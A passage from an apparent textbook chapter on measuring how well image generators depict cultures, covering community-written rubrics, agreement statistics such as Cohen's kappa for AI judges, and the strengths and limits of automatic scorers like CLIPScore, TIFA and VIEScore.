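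Gordon and colleagues tested the method on offensive online comments, not images. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, those juries changed 14% of the classifications. The method needs many ratings from each group, so two minority raters would not be enough, and it only predicts how people would judge an item they have never seen. It also does not settle who should choose the jury. A company could choose lenient raters, although anyone who saw the jury specification could object.

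In deliberation, a group discusses its views before scoring. The disability organizations in the study of preferred representation agreed on a shared position before their leads rated any pictures. This lets a community present a single position, but the data may not show that some members originally disagreed. With the wedding pictures, the two minority raters might persuade the other five or give in to them. Private ratings before and after the discussion would show who had changed their mind.

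### Comparing models without a single score

A developer who has to choose one model to release can sometimes use group scores to do so without deciding how much each group counts. In Nayak and colleagues' study, GPT-Image matched the prompts best in every country, with Imagen 3 generally second, so GPT-Image ranks first however the countries are weighted. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large usually did better than FLUX.1-dev, but not in Germany, Poland or Iran, so ranking those two requires deciding how much each country matters.

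Suppose the majority group accepts 90% of model A's pictures and 75% of model B's, while the minority group accepts 50% of A's and 70% of B's. If the majority makes up 80% of the raters, A has the higher combined score, at 82% to 74%. If the two groups count equally, B scores higher, at 72.5% to 70%. A developer who publishes only the combined score is still weighting the groups, by their shares of the raters. The developer can choose between the models by setting a rule in advance, for example that no group's acceptance may fall below 60%, which would exclude A.

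Such profiles need more raters, and when many groups are compared, some will score low by chance. When Rastogi and colleagues compared raters by one or two characteristics at a time, several groups at first seemed unusually cohesive. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only Black raters as a whole and Black raters in the two younger age groups still did.

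## Turning community judgements into a rubric

A rule that no group's acceptance may fall below 60% requires new ratings from every group each time a developer changes the model. It would take less work to ask people who know an object what they look for, list their criteria, and have others apply them to later images. Johnson and colleagues tried this with 27 people from three communities: 10 blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala, two neighbouring states in southern India. In the measurement chain, the participants contributed to the definition and the researchers built the instrument.

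Members of the research team who belong to these communities chose two objects for each.

| Community | Object | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people, UK | Guide cane | A cane that the user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles |
| | Braille notetaker | An electronic device for writing notes and reading them by touch |
| Tamil Nadu | Pallanguzhi | A board game in which two players collect shells or seeds from rows of pits |
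| | Mridangam | A two-headed drum used in South Indian classical music |
| Kerala | Kasavu saree | A handwoven off-white saree with a gold border |
| | Chundan Vallam | A long racing boat with a raised prow |

### From conversation to checklist

Participants met online and discussed 10 pictures of each assistive device or 16 of each Indian object. Most of the pictures came from two image generators, and the researchers added some real photographs. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five. Each blind participant brought a partner they knew, usually sighted, and the facilitator read out a description of each picture. A blind member of the research team had chosen the features that every description of a cane should cover, such as shape, material and colour. The descriptions made the pictures accessible, but blind participants could object only to features that the description or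 their partner mentioned.

Unlike in the procedure by Kiden and colleagues, participants in the workshops were told what the pictures were for. A media company in the UK wanted pictures for people making slides, and a company in India was planning a tourism advertisement. Participants said whether the company could show each picture, and why. They then listed what a good depiction most needs to include.

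The researchers turned these conversations into rubrics in four steps:

1. Separate the *criteria*, which are visible features that participants mentioned, from the *justifications*, which are their reasons for caring about them.
2. Drop criteria that participants disagreed about strongly or considered less essential.
3. Group the remaining criteria under the reasons participants had given.
4. Word each one so that a rater can answer yes or no, and accept a picture only if it meets all of them.

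For example, participants complained that some of the generated canes looked like walking sticks. The curved handle became a criterion. The justification was that mostly sighted people use walking sticks, so the picture hid an object that belongs to blind people's own culture. This is the complete rubric for the guide cane:

| Reason | What the picture must satisfy |
|---|---|
| A blind person could use the object | The cane is not deformed |
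| | The handle is not curved |
| | The cane is a long stick, about five feet |
| | The body has white sections |
| | There is a tip at the bottom |
| Nobody would confuse it with an object used mainly by sighted people | It is not a wooden walking stick |
| | It has no decorative stripes like a candy cane |

All three communities cared about whether the object would work and whether people would recognize it as theirs. Participants from Tamil Nadu explained that a player tunes the Mridangam with the leather straps along its body, so the rubric requires straps. Participants from Kerala said they recognize their saree by its colour and border: "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree". Someone comparing a picture with a reference photograph might notice the missing straps or border, but wouldn't learn from the photograph why these matter more than the colour of the wood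 or the background.

Requiring a picture to meet every criterion is simple, but it makes pictures of objects with long lists less likely to pass. If a picture has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it has a 70% chance of passing a list of seven and a 60% chance of passing a list of ten. A single criterion can also decide the result. When the researchers later scored 50 new pictures of the Chundan Vallam, 49 had a stern of the wrong shape, which was enough to fail them, and the other picture failed on a different criterion.

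### What GPT-4o wrote

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a rubric for each object. It required a braille notetaker to have "a screen or output display for visual feedback", which a blind user can't see and many of these devices don't have. For the guide cane, it required a red band near the bottom, although red tape often signals that the user is deafblind. The Mridangam rubric left out the black circular patch on each drumhead, which is essential to the drum's tone. GPT-4o did best on the Kasavu saree. Its rubric largely matched the community's, but it allowed silk, while the participants insisted on cotton.

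These are mostly factual mistakes. A manufacturer's catalogue could correct the error about the screen, and a book about Indian drums could supply the missing detail about the black patch. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one may get both right. The errors are a good reason to have someone knowledgeable check an AI-written rubric, but not proof that a community has to write it.

The notetaker's keyboard is better evidence for that. Real notetakers have either a QWERTY keyboard, like an ordinary computer, or a braille keyboard with a few keys on each side of a space bar. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it emphasizes reading and writing by touch. The braille keyboard also suits their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology. Because both keyboards are accurate, no photograph or catalogue can settle which one a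 picture ought to show, and even complete knowledge of notetakers would not replace asking blind people.

Yet the finished rubric accepts either keyboard, so it leaves out the participants' preference for the braille one. This is hard to avoid when a picture must meet every criterion, because the researchers can only allow the QWERTY keyboard or forbid it. Weighted criteria, like those for the car-shaped mailbox, could give extra points for a braille keyboard without failing an accurate picture of a QWERTY one.

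### Checking the rubrics against the participants

Johnson and colleagues applied the finished rubrics to the 84 workshop pictures and compared the results with the participants' majority judgements. The results matched those judgements for over 80% of the pictures of each object. But participants' judgements of these same pictures had shaped the rubrics, so a good match was likely, as the researchers acknowledge. A stricter test would use new pictures and new participants.

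Participants also disagreed more than the majority judgements show. They were divided on 33% of the pictures overall and on 63% of those of the Pallanguzhi. Only four people discussed that game, so some pictures could have split them evenly, and the researchers counted ties as rejections.

Participants accepted about 24 of the 84 pictures, by the researchers' count. A rubric that rejected everything would have matched 71% of the majority judgements, while the real rubrics matched about 85%. This improvement doesn't hold for every object. The Mridangam rubric rejected all 16 pictures and matched the majority on 14 of them, because participants had accepted only two.

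Altogether the rubrics accepted about 15 pictures, so they were stricter than the people whose judgements inspired them. This may be partly because one failure was enough to reject a picture, and partly because the researchers counted "needs improvement", the middle answer on the scale used in the Indian workshops, as acceptance.

The researchers then made 50 new pictures of each object, ten with each of five image models. The researcher who had run the workshops for an object also scored its pictures. Only 44 of the 300 passed, and 29 of those came from GPT Image-1, the newest model. The rubric also made it easy to describe the failures, which a developer can act on more easily than an average rating of 2 out of 5. GPT Image-1 mostly went wrong on drums by adding decorative patterns, while the other models left out the black patch entirely.

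A second researcher, who had not taken part in the workshops, scored the same pictures. The two researchers agreed on all the boats, because every boat failed, but on only 64% of the guide canes. Some disagreements came from ambiguous wording. One researcher read "sections that are a white color" as requiring at least two white sections, but the rubric's author had meant that one was enough.

Other criteria depended on what the first researcher remembered. The saree rubric forbids "heavy embellishments". Participants had accepted decoration woven into the gold border and objected to extra decoration on the body of the saree, but the criterion doesn't mention this difference, so only someone who heard the participants can apply it as intended. Clearer wording or a few example pictures would fix this.

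### A model judge and the Pallanguzhi board

Johnson and colleagues also tried using an AI model, or model judge, to do the scoring. They gave GPT-4o each new picture with the rubric and its reasons, and averaged the results of five runs. Depending on the object, the judge's verdicts matched the researcher's on 78% to 88% of the pictures. However, most of the pictures were bad, so a judge could often match the researcher just by rejecting them.

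For the Pallanguzhi, the averages correspond to roughly these numbers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher accepts | 2 | 7 |
| Researcher rejects | 4 | 37 |

The judge and the researcher agreed on 39 of the 50 pictures, or 78%. A program that always answered "inappropriate" would have agreed with the researcher on 41, or 82%. The judge accepted only about two of the nine pictures that the researcher accepted.

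*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The expected agreement comes from how often each rater accepts a picture. The researcher accepted 18% of the Pallanguzhi pictures and the judge 12%. If their answers were unrelated, both would accept 0.18 × 0.12 of the pictures, or about 2%, and both would reject 0.82 × 0.88, or about 72%. The expected agreement is therefore 0.743, and

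kappa = (0.78 − 0.743) ÷ (1 − 0.743) = 0.14

For the guide cane, the researcher accepted 40% and the judge 44%, so the expected agreement is 0.40 × 0.44 + 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.512. They actually agreed on 84%, which gives a kappa of 0.67. The two objects differ by only six percentage points in raw agreement, but the judge was useful for canes and close to guessing for the board game. The same calculation for all six objects, from the published averages, gives:

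| Object | Accepted by the researcher, of 50 | Judge's agreement | Agreement if every picture is rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 20 | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Kasavu saree | 6 | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Mridangam | 5 | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Braille notetaker | 4 | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi | 9 | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 83% | 100% | 0.00 |

The guide cane was the only item on which the judge beat the program that rejects every picture. That comparison is a little unfair to the judge, because the program never finds a good picture and has a kappa of zero. For the saree, the judge accepted 87% of the few pictures the researcher accepted. With so few acceptable pictures, one or two different answers would noticeably change most of these kappas.

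The results for individual criteria help explain why the judge failed to recognize good Pallanguzhi boards. Nine pictures passed the whole rubric, and only nine passed the criterion that the playing pieces are cowrie shells or tamarind seeds, so these must be the same nine. The judge accepted the pieces in only about a quarter of those nine, so this one criterion may account for most of its failures.

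This mistake would also distort a comparison of image models. GPT Image-1 made eight of the nine acceptable boards, but the judge accepted only about two of the nine. It could therefore have rated at most about four of GPT Image-1's ten boards as acceptable, even if it wrongly accepted both of the model's unacceptable boards.

Across all six rubrics, the judge agreed with the researcher more than 80% of the time on 44% of the criteria, and less than half the time on 10% of them. It did worst on shapes, arrangements and materials. It rated the braille as valid in 66% of the notetaker pictures, compared with 10% for the researcher. To the participants, unreadable braille defeats the purpose of the device. The judge agreed with the researcher 98% of the time that a cane had white sections, but every cane had them, so this is little evidence that the judge can tell when they are missing.

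Newer judges don't necessarily remove the problem. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities and five AI judges, including GPT-5.5, used the same rubric to score the same illustrated stories about living with diabetes from 0 to 100. The judges' scores correlated strongly with those of the Luo participants, at 0.82 to 0.89, but none had a statistically significant correlation with the AmaXhosa participants' scores after correction for multiple comparisons. For the Xichangana stories, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high. Validating a judge only with Luo participants would not have revealed either problem.

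### What the checklist leaves out

Participants disagreed about whether a guide cane should have red reflective tape, so Johnson and colleagues left the tape out of the rubric. That seems sensible for an ordinary cane, since the rubric then neither requires nor forbids the tape. But if the prompt asks for a deafblind person's cane, the tape may be the most important detail. Raters can also face the same dispute under another criterion, because they still have to decide when red bands on a white cane become candy-cane stripes.

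The researchers concede that dropping contested criteria risks reproducing the dominant view within a community. They could instead have kept the tape on the list, marked it as disputed, and reported separately how many pictures include it.

The researchers also decided what to drop. They describe their workshops as consultation, in which participants contribute opinions but don't control the result. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, found that most projects of this kind ask people about particular details of a system and leave the main decisions to its designers. If the blind participants had controlled the rubric, they might have kept the braille keyboard in it.

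A second limit comes from judging objects in isolation. In the UK workshops, the facilitator asked participants to focus on the object and ignore the scene. If the blindfolded person in the study by Mack and colleagues held a perfect white cane, the picture would pass all seven criteria despite the stereotype. Participants also had a stated use in mind, such as slides or a tourism advertisement, but the instructions to the model judge omitted it.

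The finished rubric is therefore a thin test again, but it is better than one that researchers compile from an online database, because people who use the objects chose what it checks. It may be enough for the weaver who wants a fifth band on the cloth.

It would serve the parents of the classroom picture less well. Suppose they listed their objections as "no cracked walls", "no bare feet" and "no children gazing up at the camera". The charity-poster picture would fail this rubric, but so would an honest photograph of the neglected school for the news report. A picture with mended walls and new shoes could pass and still look pitiful in a way nobody had listed. The parents objected to what the details suggested together, in a particular setting, and a list of separate features can only approximate that.

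The stories in the study by Ochieng and colleagues failed in similar ways. One contained a Kikuyu name among details that belonged to other cultures, and the name felt "thrown in". The story would still have earned credit on a checklist that included a Kikuyu name. Other stories had no obvious mistakes but lacked character. An AmaXhosa participant called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

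### Workshops for a thousand objects

Johnson and colleagues needed 13 workshops for six objects. At that rate, CUBE, the benchmark by Kannen and colleagues, would take more than 2,000 workshops for its roughly 1,000 objects, which come from only eight countries. A rubric made with one community also may not suit another. Johnson and colleagues warn that blind people in Tanzania might want different things from a picture of a guide cane. Companies that sell one model everywhere would have to deal with thousands of communities, and Johnson and colleagues accept that their method can't be applied on that scale.

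Discussing whole scenes takes even longer. In a study by Ochieng and colleagues, each participant practised for a week and then scored about 40 stories alone. The focus groups that followed took about 30 hours to cover one subject across five communities.

The cost is partly a matter of priorities, since two thousand workshops are far beyond a university team but a company the size of OpenAI might be able to run them. Finding the people may be harder. Kim, Balloli and colleagues describe identifying and reaching all the relevant groups as a continuing practical problem for projects that involve communities in AI design.

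Even when its members are willing to take part, a community has to compete for a developer's attention. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, point out that a general-purpose model affects a vast number of groups, which all depend on one developer's time and resources. They propose a shared layer between the model and its uses, with technical tools, norms and governance for a particular field, such as journalism. Under this approach, disability organizations might maintain one set of rubrics for every developer to use, so that blind people wouldn't have to explain white canes to each company. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People*, also thinks the conflict between local input and centralized systems can be resolved, and argues that affected communities can direct developers to problems worth solving.

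Another option is to involve people deeply in defining what to measure, then apply the resulting instrument many times without them. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*. They held six workshops in which 23 people examined an existing definition of erasure, which covers statements that deny a social group's existence or dismiss its needs. Participants largely agreed with the definition but found gaps and questioned some of its boundaries. Revising a draft like this probably takes less work than starting from nothing, though the study didn't compare the two.

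The rubrics save effort only if applying them takes little work. The six rubrics contain 48 criteria, so scoring 50 pictures of each object takes 2,400 yes-or-no answers. If the model judge can't recognize tamarind seeds, a person has to give at least some of those answers. Developers could let the judge handle the criteria it has proved reliable on and leave the rest to people. They could also rewrite criteria to make them easier for the judge, as Johnson and colleagues suggest, but they would need to ask the community whether the new wording still covers what it cared about. Otherwise the rubrics might keep criteria that are easy to judge, such as the colour of the cane, but lose harder ones, such as whether braille is readable.

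AI could also help with the drafting. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 model to draft definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. In one version, the drafting followed a discussion among simulated experts. The drafts were detailed but inconsistent. One defined its target groups by characteristics such as nationality, then omitted some of these from the list for raters. Another entry was circular, defining race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". The two human reviewers each spent about 15 hours checking three definitions of one concept and the documents behind them. Agarwal and colleagues recommend such drafts as a starting point and say that simulated experts can't replace real ones or the communities affected.

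Johnson and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for images. A few community members would review an AI-written rubric, and researchers would hold full workshops only if it was badly wrong. This would have caught the mistake about the notetaker's screen and might have made a workshop on the saree unnecessary. It works less well for preferences, because people checking a draft look for mistakes, not missing preferences. A blind reviewer could read that a notetaker may have either keyboard, agree that this is true, and not say which one she would prefer the image to show unless somebody asked.

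## Using automatic scorers in place of viewers

A developer who compares dozens of versions of a model on thousands of pictures can't show most of them to people, so the developer uses programs called automatic scorers to rate them instead. What these programs can detect depends on what they compare each picture with.

### Similarity, questions, preferences and reasons

The fastest scorers compare a picture with the words of its prompt. Many use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text into another list of the same length. Training makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more alike, and the lists for mismatched pairs less alike. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a score:

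CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the list for the text and v is the list for the picture. Their cosine, cos(c, v), is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. In practice it ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores between 0 and 1. For example, a cosine of 0.28 gives a score of 0.70. One ordinary graphics card can score about 4,000 text-picture pairs a minute.

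Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to rate captions that programs had written for existing photographs, not to judge generated images. They also tested it on a dataset by Shekhar and colleagues, which pairs correct captions with copies that have one noun swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The correct caption got the higher score 87% of the time. CLIPScore did less well on news captions, which depend on knowledge from outside the picture. Judgements of cultural representation often depend on such knowledge too.

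A second approach breaks the prompt into questions. In *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a language model takes a prompt such as "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean" and generates questions with answers, including "Is there an ocean?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question where the two answers differ. A third model then answers the remaining questions from the image.

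score = answers that match the prompt ÷ number of questions

If nine of twelve answers match, the picture scores 0.75, and the developer can see which three details are wrong. TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

TIFA drops any question whose answer isn't in the prompt, so it doesn't check for details the prompt leaves out. The prompt for a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding produces questions about the bride, the groom, the vows and the wedding, but none about the sacred fire or the priest. A picture without them can therefore score 1.0. A better question-answering model would help only if it answered no to "Is this a Hindu wedding?" because the fire was missing, which would require knowledge that didn't come from the prompt. TIFA misses unwanted additions for the same reason, since "A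 primary school classroom" produces no question about bare feet.

CLIPScore is less strictly tied to the prompt, because CLIP has learned what usually appears in pictures with similar captions. A fire might well raise a wedding picture's score. But the same associations can also raise the scores of pictures with stereotypes or plain mistakes. Malakouti and colleagues give the example of "elephant ant man", an Indonesian game like rock-paper-scissors. CLIPScore gave a higher score to a culturally wrong picture of the game that contained elephants.

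Other scorers learn from people's choices. *ImageReward* (2023) presents a model trained on 137,000 comparisons by experts. Such training raises the preferred picture's score relative to the other picture's. The score can reflect qualities that nobody wrote down, but those qualities are the ones that mattered to the people who chose.

General preferences can be a poor guide to cultural representation. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared its own ratings with votes from Image Arena, where visitors choose the better of two pictures. Based on those votes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat the much older version 1.5 about 93% of the time. But when people from the relevant countries rated how likely they would be to find such an image there, the two models averaged 2.99 and 2.72 out of 5.

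Model judges, like the one that scored the guide canes, can give reasons as well as scores. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used a model to rate each picture and explain the rating, without extra training. With GPT-4o as the judge, the scores correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings across seven kinds of image task, while people's ratings correlated at 0.45 with one another. A judge like this could flag the missing fire if it has learned about Hindu weddings and its instructions allow for unstated expectations.

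### A test against raters from ten countries

Nayak and colleagues used their ratings from ten countries to test all four kinds of scorer. UnifiedReward, a model judge trained on human ratings and preferences, had the highest correlation with people's ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt, at 0.31. VIEScore reached 0.30. The correlation between human raters was 0.38. CLIPScore did poorly throughout, and TIFA also did worse than UnifiedReward and VIEScore. Nayak and colleagues suggest this may be because TIFA covers only what the prompt states.

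The correlation of 0.38 between raters matters because a program can't be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with one another. The program's 0.31 is therefore better than it looks next to a perfect 1, but comparing it with 0.38 overstates how close the program comes to a person. Suppose raters share a view of each picture, and each rater adds some independent error. If two raters correlate at 0.38, each correlates with the shared view at about √0.38, or 0.62, and the average of three raters does so at about 0.80. The program's correlation with the shared view is then at most about 0.31 ÷ 0.62, or 0.50.

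The best program did somewhat worse than one rater and much worse than three. Running it three times wouldn't make it match three raters, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. If different groups of raters hold different views, there isn't a single shared view for it to predict.

VIEScore's explanations matched people's less well than its scores did. Nayak and colleagues had four language models grade how far VIEScore's explanations covered the same concerns as the raters', using images for which at least two raters had explained a fault. The average grade was 2.19 out of 5. These grades also come from AI models, though the researchers reviewed 100 of them and found them consistent. A developer who acted on VIEScore's explanations would often fix something other than what the raters had complained about.

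Giving GPT-4o the human raters' guidelines, which distinguish explicit from implicit expectations, raised the grade for its reasons to 2.37 and its correlation from 0.30 to 0.32, a statistically significant but small gain. Training on human ratings made more difference. The model underlying UnifiedReward had a correlation of only 0.17 before this training. The training wasn't specifically about culture, so much of the improvement may come from learning how people rate pictures in general.

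The researchers also used VIEScore to rate the pictures made from lengthened prompts. Those scores were higher, but raters from the ten countries might not have noticed an improvement.

### Measuring how much help a model needs

Rege and colleagues wanted a score that needs no reference photographs, so they looked at how a generated image changes as the prompt includes more attributes. When the prompt was only "banku", the name of a Ghanaian dumpling, an image model drew a bank. When the prompt also included Ghana, the model drew a man. It drew something like a dumpling only once the prompt included the fact that banku is a dumpling.

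One of their scores compares pictures with the model's own pictures of the general category:

change = similarity to dumplings when the prompt names banku as a dumpling − similarity when it says only "banku"

With the name alone, the similarity was 0.49 for banku and 0.83 for pierogi, the Polish dumpling, so the pierogi score had much less room to rise. If naming the category raised the banku score to 0.80, the increase of 0.31 would suggest that the model hadn't learned the word "banku".

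The researchers tested this and other scores on 300 cultural artifacts from 64 countries. Three people from each country judged the pictures. These are the rank correlations for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with the sign reversed for the change score, since less change should mean a better picture:

| Scorer | Could one find this image in your country? | Does it show the named thing? | Does it resemble four real photographs? |
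|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the prompt names the category | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Similarity to the name, category and country in words | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| PickScore, a preference model | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Similarity to real photographs | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Every scorer predicted resemblance better than it predicted whether the image would fit the country. Someone who used one of these scorers to measure cultural representation would mostly be measuring whether the object looked right. Even the question about finding the image in the country doesn't cover whether people there would want to be shown that way.

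A model can also get a good change score by drawing a generic dumpling whenever it reads "banku", because its images will change little, although a Ghanaian might not recognize the dish. How well the score matches the judgements also depends on the image model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score's correlations with all three judgements were close to zero.

Rege and colleagues also tested the quality-weighted Vendi score that Kannen and colleagues had used in CUBE, and found that it had almost no correlation with any of the three judgements. This is a good reason not to present the score as evidence that pictures represent a culture well, though it could still be a good measure of variety.

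### Penalties for what doesn't belong

Malakouti and colleagues addressed the problem of unstated expectations more directly. The lists that language models wrote for each activity let their program register an absence that the prompt never mentions. The program also penalizes additions:

- alignment = expected details found ÷ all expected details
- hallucination = details found that match nothing on the list ÷ all details found
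- exaggeration = how much more strongly the picture matches a stereotype than real photographs do
- faithfulness = (alignment + (1 − hallucination) + (1 − exaggeration)) ÷ 3

For activities in the Global North, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 0.40 for alignment, 0.46 for hallucination and 0.10 for exaggeration. Subtracting the last two scores from 1 and averaging the results with alignment gives a faithfulness score of (0.40 + 0.54 + 0.90) ÷ 3, or 0.61.

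The researchers asked people from 11 countries how well pictures showed an activity in their own country, then compared the answers with several scorers:

| Scorer | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3, a smaller open model, asked the raters' question | 0.20 |
| VIEScore, using GPT-4o | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness score, using InternVL3 | 0.47 |
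| GPT-4o, asked the raters' question | 0.48 |
| Another person | 0.58 |

The paper's method reached a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for a model judge. The paper describes this 0.27-point increase as 27%, but the correlation more than doubled. GPT-4o did just as well without the lists or the penalties. The procedure seems to have made up for a weaker model's lack of knowledge, so a stronger judge may gain less from it.

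The wording of the question also made a large difference. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.35 with VIEScore's instructions and 0.48 when it answered the same question as the raters. Using the raters' question is an easy change, and developers should try it before building anything more complicated.

Most of the faithfulness score's success came from the list of expected details. Alignment alone had a correlation of 0.41, which rose to 0.44 with the penalty for hallucination and 0.47 with the one for exaggeration. Raters judged 90% of the listed details correct, but an authentic detail still counts as a hallucination if the language models left it off the list. This is most likely to harm families whose customs are seldom written about.

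### When the scorers disagree with one another

Research on art criticism shows how hard it is to score interpretation automatically, although it concerns texts about existing artworks, not generated images. A critic might name the plum blossoms and the technique in a Chinese ink painting but miss that the blossoms stand for resilience. *VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such observations into five levels, from visual perception to philosophical aesthetics.

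Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, had 15 AI models write critiques of 294 artworks from six traditions. They scored each critique with four automatic indicators based on simple features of the text, such as how many of a tradition's concepts the critique mentioned. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 compare each critique with an expert's and rate it on five qualities.

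Yu, Wen and colleagues measured agreement between the indicators and the judge with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two scorers always give the same score and about 0 if their scores are unrelated. It was below 0.2 for every indicator and 0.02 for the count of concepts. They conclude that the indicators and the judge measure different constructs. That is plausible, since a critique can mention "ink technique" without explaining how the painter used it. But the intraclass correlation also falls when one scorer gives consistently higher scores, and the count of concepts averaged 4.12 while the judge averaged 3.27. The same count had an ordinary correlation of 0.53 with human experts' scores, so it did reflect something that experts value.

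The model judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, disagreed more seriously, with an intraclass correlation of −0.50 over 150 critiques. A difference in strictness can pull the correlation towards zero but not below it, so the two judges must have tended to give higher scores to different critiques, which averaging their scores would have hidden.

The researchers therefore kept one judge and adjusted its scores to match human ratings. On critiques they hadn't used for the adjustment, this reduced the average error only from 0.454 to 0.446 points, and increased the error for Islamic and Indian art.

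### Scoring the values in a picture

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most ambitious attempts to score something other than visible objects. Its prompts leave a social relationship open, such as "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". A picture of the teacher leading while pupils raise their hands suggests hierarchy, while one of her leaning towards a pupil to listen suggests equality. The program checks each picture for evidence of both, and covers six such contrasts from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede.

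The method comes in two versions. One lists possible evidence from the prompt before any picture exists, and the other looks for evidence in each finished picture. In both, three AI models propose evidence and three check it, and at least two of the checkers must agree. The version that starts from the picture matched the majority view of five human reviewers 80% to 83% of the time, depending on which list of evidence the reviewers had assessed. The version that starts from the prompt matched it 68% to 78% of the time.

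The two versions led to opposite conclusions about the image models' general tendency on one contrast, how much people avoid uncertainty. The reviewers' judgements favoured the version that started from the picture, which included evidence that the other version's checklist didn't cover. A checklist made in advance can therefore reverse a result as well as make it less clear.

The human check covered only 20 pictures. The reviewers could add their own evidence, but they also assessed evidence the program had proposed, which probably brought their answers closer to the program's. Because the six contrasts are fixed, the program cannot record the objection of the parents who thought the classroom picture looked like a charity appeal.

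### Checks before trusting a scorer

Developers should compare a scorer with people on images that played no part in building it and that come from the models they intend to test. The failure of the change score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows why the choice of image model matters. Shared training data can also distort a comparison. Rege and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion models did particularly well when scored with a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a collection of web images also used to train those models. Hessel and colleagues guarded against a related problem, that CLIP might have memorized the test images, by gathering 250 personal photographs that nobody had posted online. When developers tune an image model to raise a scorer's ratings, as *ImageReward* did, that scorer shouldn't be the only judge of the model.

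The fresh images should include real photographs. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models describe 374 museum objects, then had an image generator draw each object from its description. GPT-4.1-mini named the recorded culture for 52% of the original photographs and for 55% to 59% of the drawings, depending on which model wrote the description. The increase was clearly larger than chance for only two of the five models. The drawings almost never preserved the particular object. A scorer that gives higher marks to images that look recognizably Japanese or Greek could therefore rate a typical-looking invented object above a photograph of a real one.

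Results for each culture are essential, because a good overall correlation can hide a scorer that is useless within every country. Take three pictures from each of two countries:

| Picture | People's rating, from 1 to 5 | Program's score, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, first | 3 | 80 |
| Country A, second | 4 | 90 |
| Country A, third | 5 | 80 |
| Country B, first | 1 | 30 |
| Country B, second | 2 | 40 |
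| Country B, third | 3 | 30 |

The rank correlation is 0.72 over all six pictures but exactly 0 within each country. The program's scores reflect only that country A's pictures are better on the whole, so they can't help anyone choose between two pictures of country B.

Real scorers also recognize some regions' cultures better than others. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini recognized the recorded culture in 80% of the photographs of objects from East Asia and 25% of those from the Americas. Many of the models used as judges in these tests are now old, but newer models still need the same check, as GPT-5.5's results for the AmaXhosa stories showed.

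Developers also need separate results for each dimension. Good results on resemblance to photographs don't establish that a scorer can detect an insult. To test a scorer on connotation, developers first need ratings from people who were asked about connotation, and most of the human ratings in these studies are answers to a different question.

Finally, someone from the culture should read a sample of the judge's reasons. Rege and colleagues did this and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash had praised Chinese details in a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival, a mistake the score alone would not have revealed.

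A developer can also test whether a judge's stated reason affects its score. If the judge gives the classroom picture a low score and the stated reason is the cracked wall, the developer can edit out the crack, leave everything else unchanged and run the judge again. If the score stays the same, the crack probably had little effect on it.
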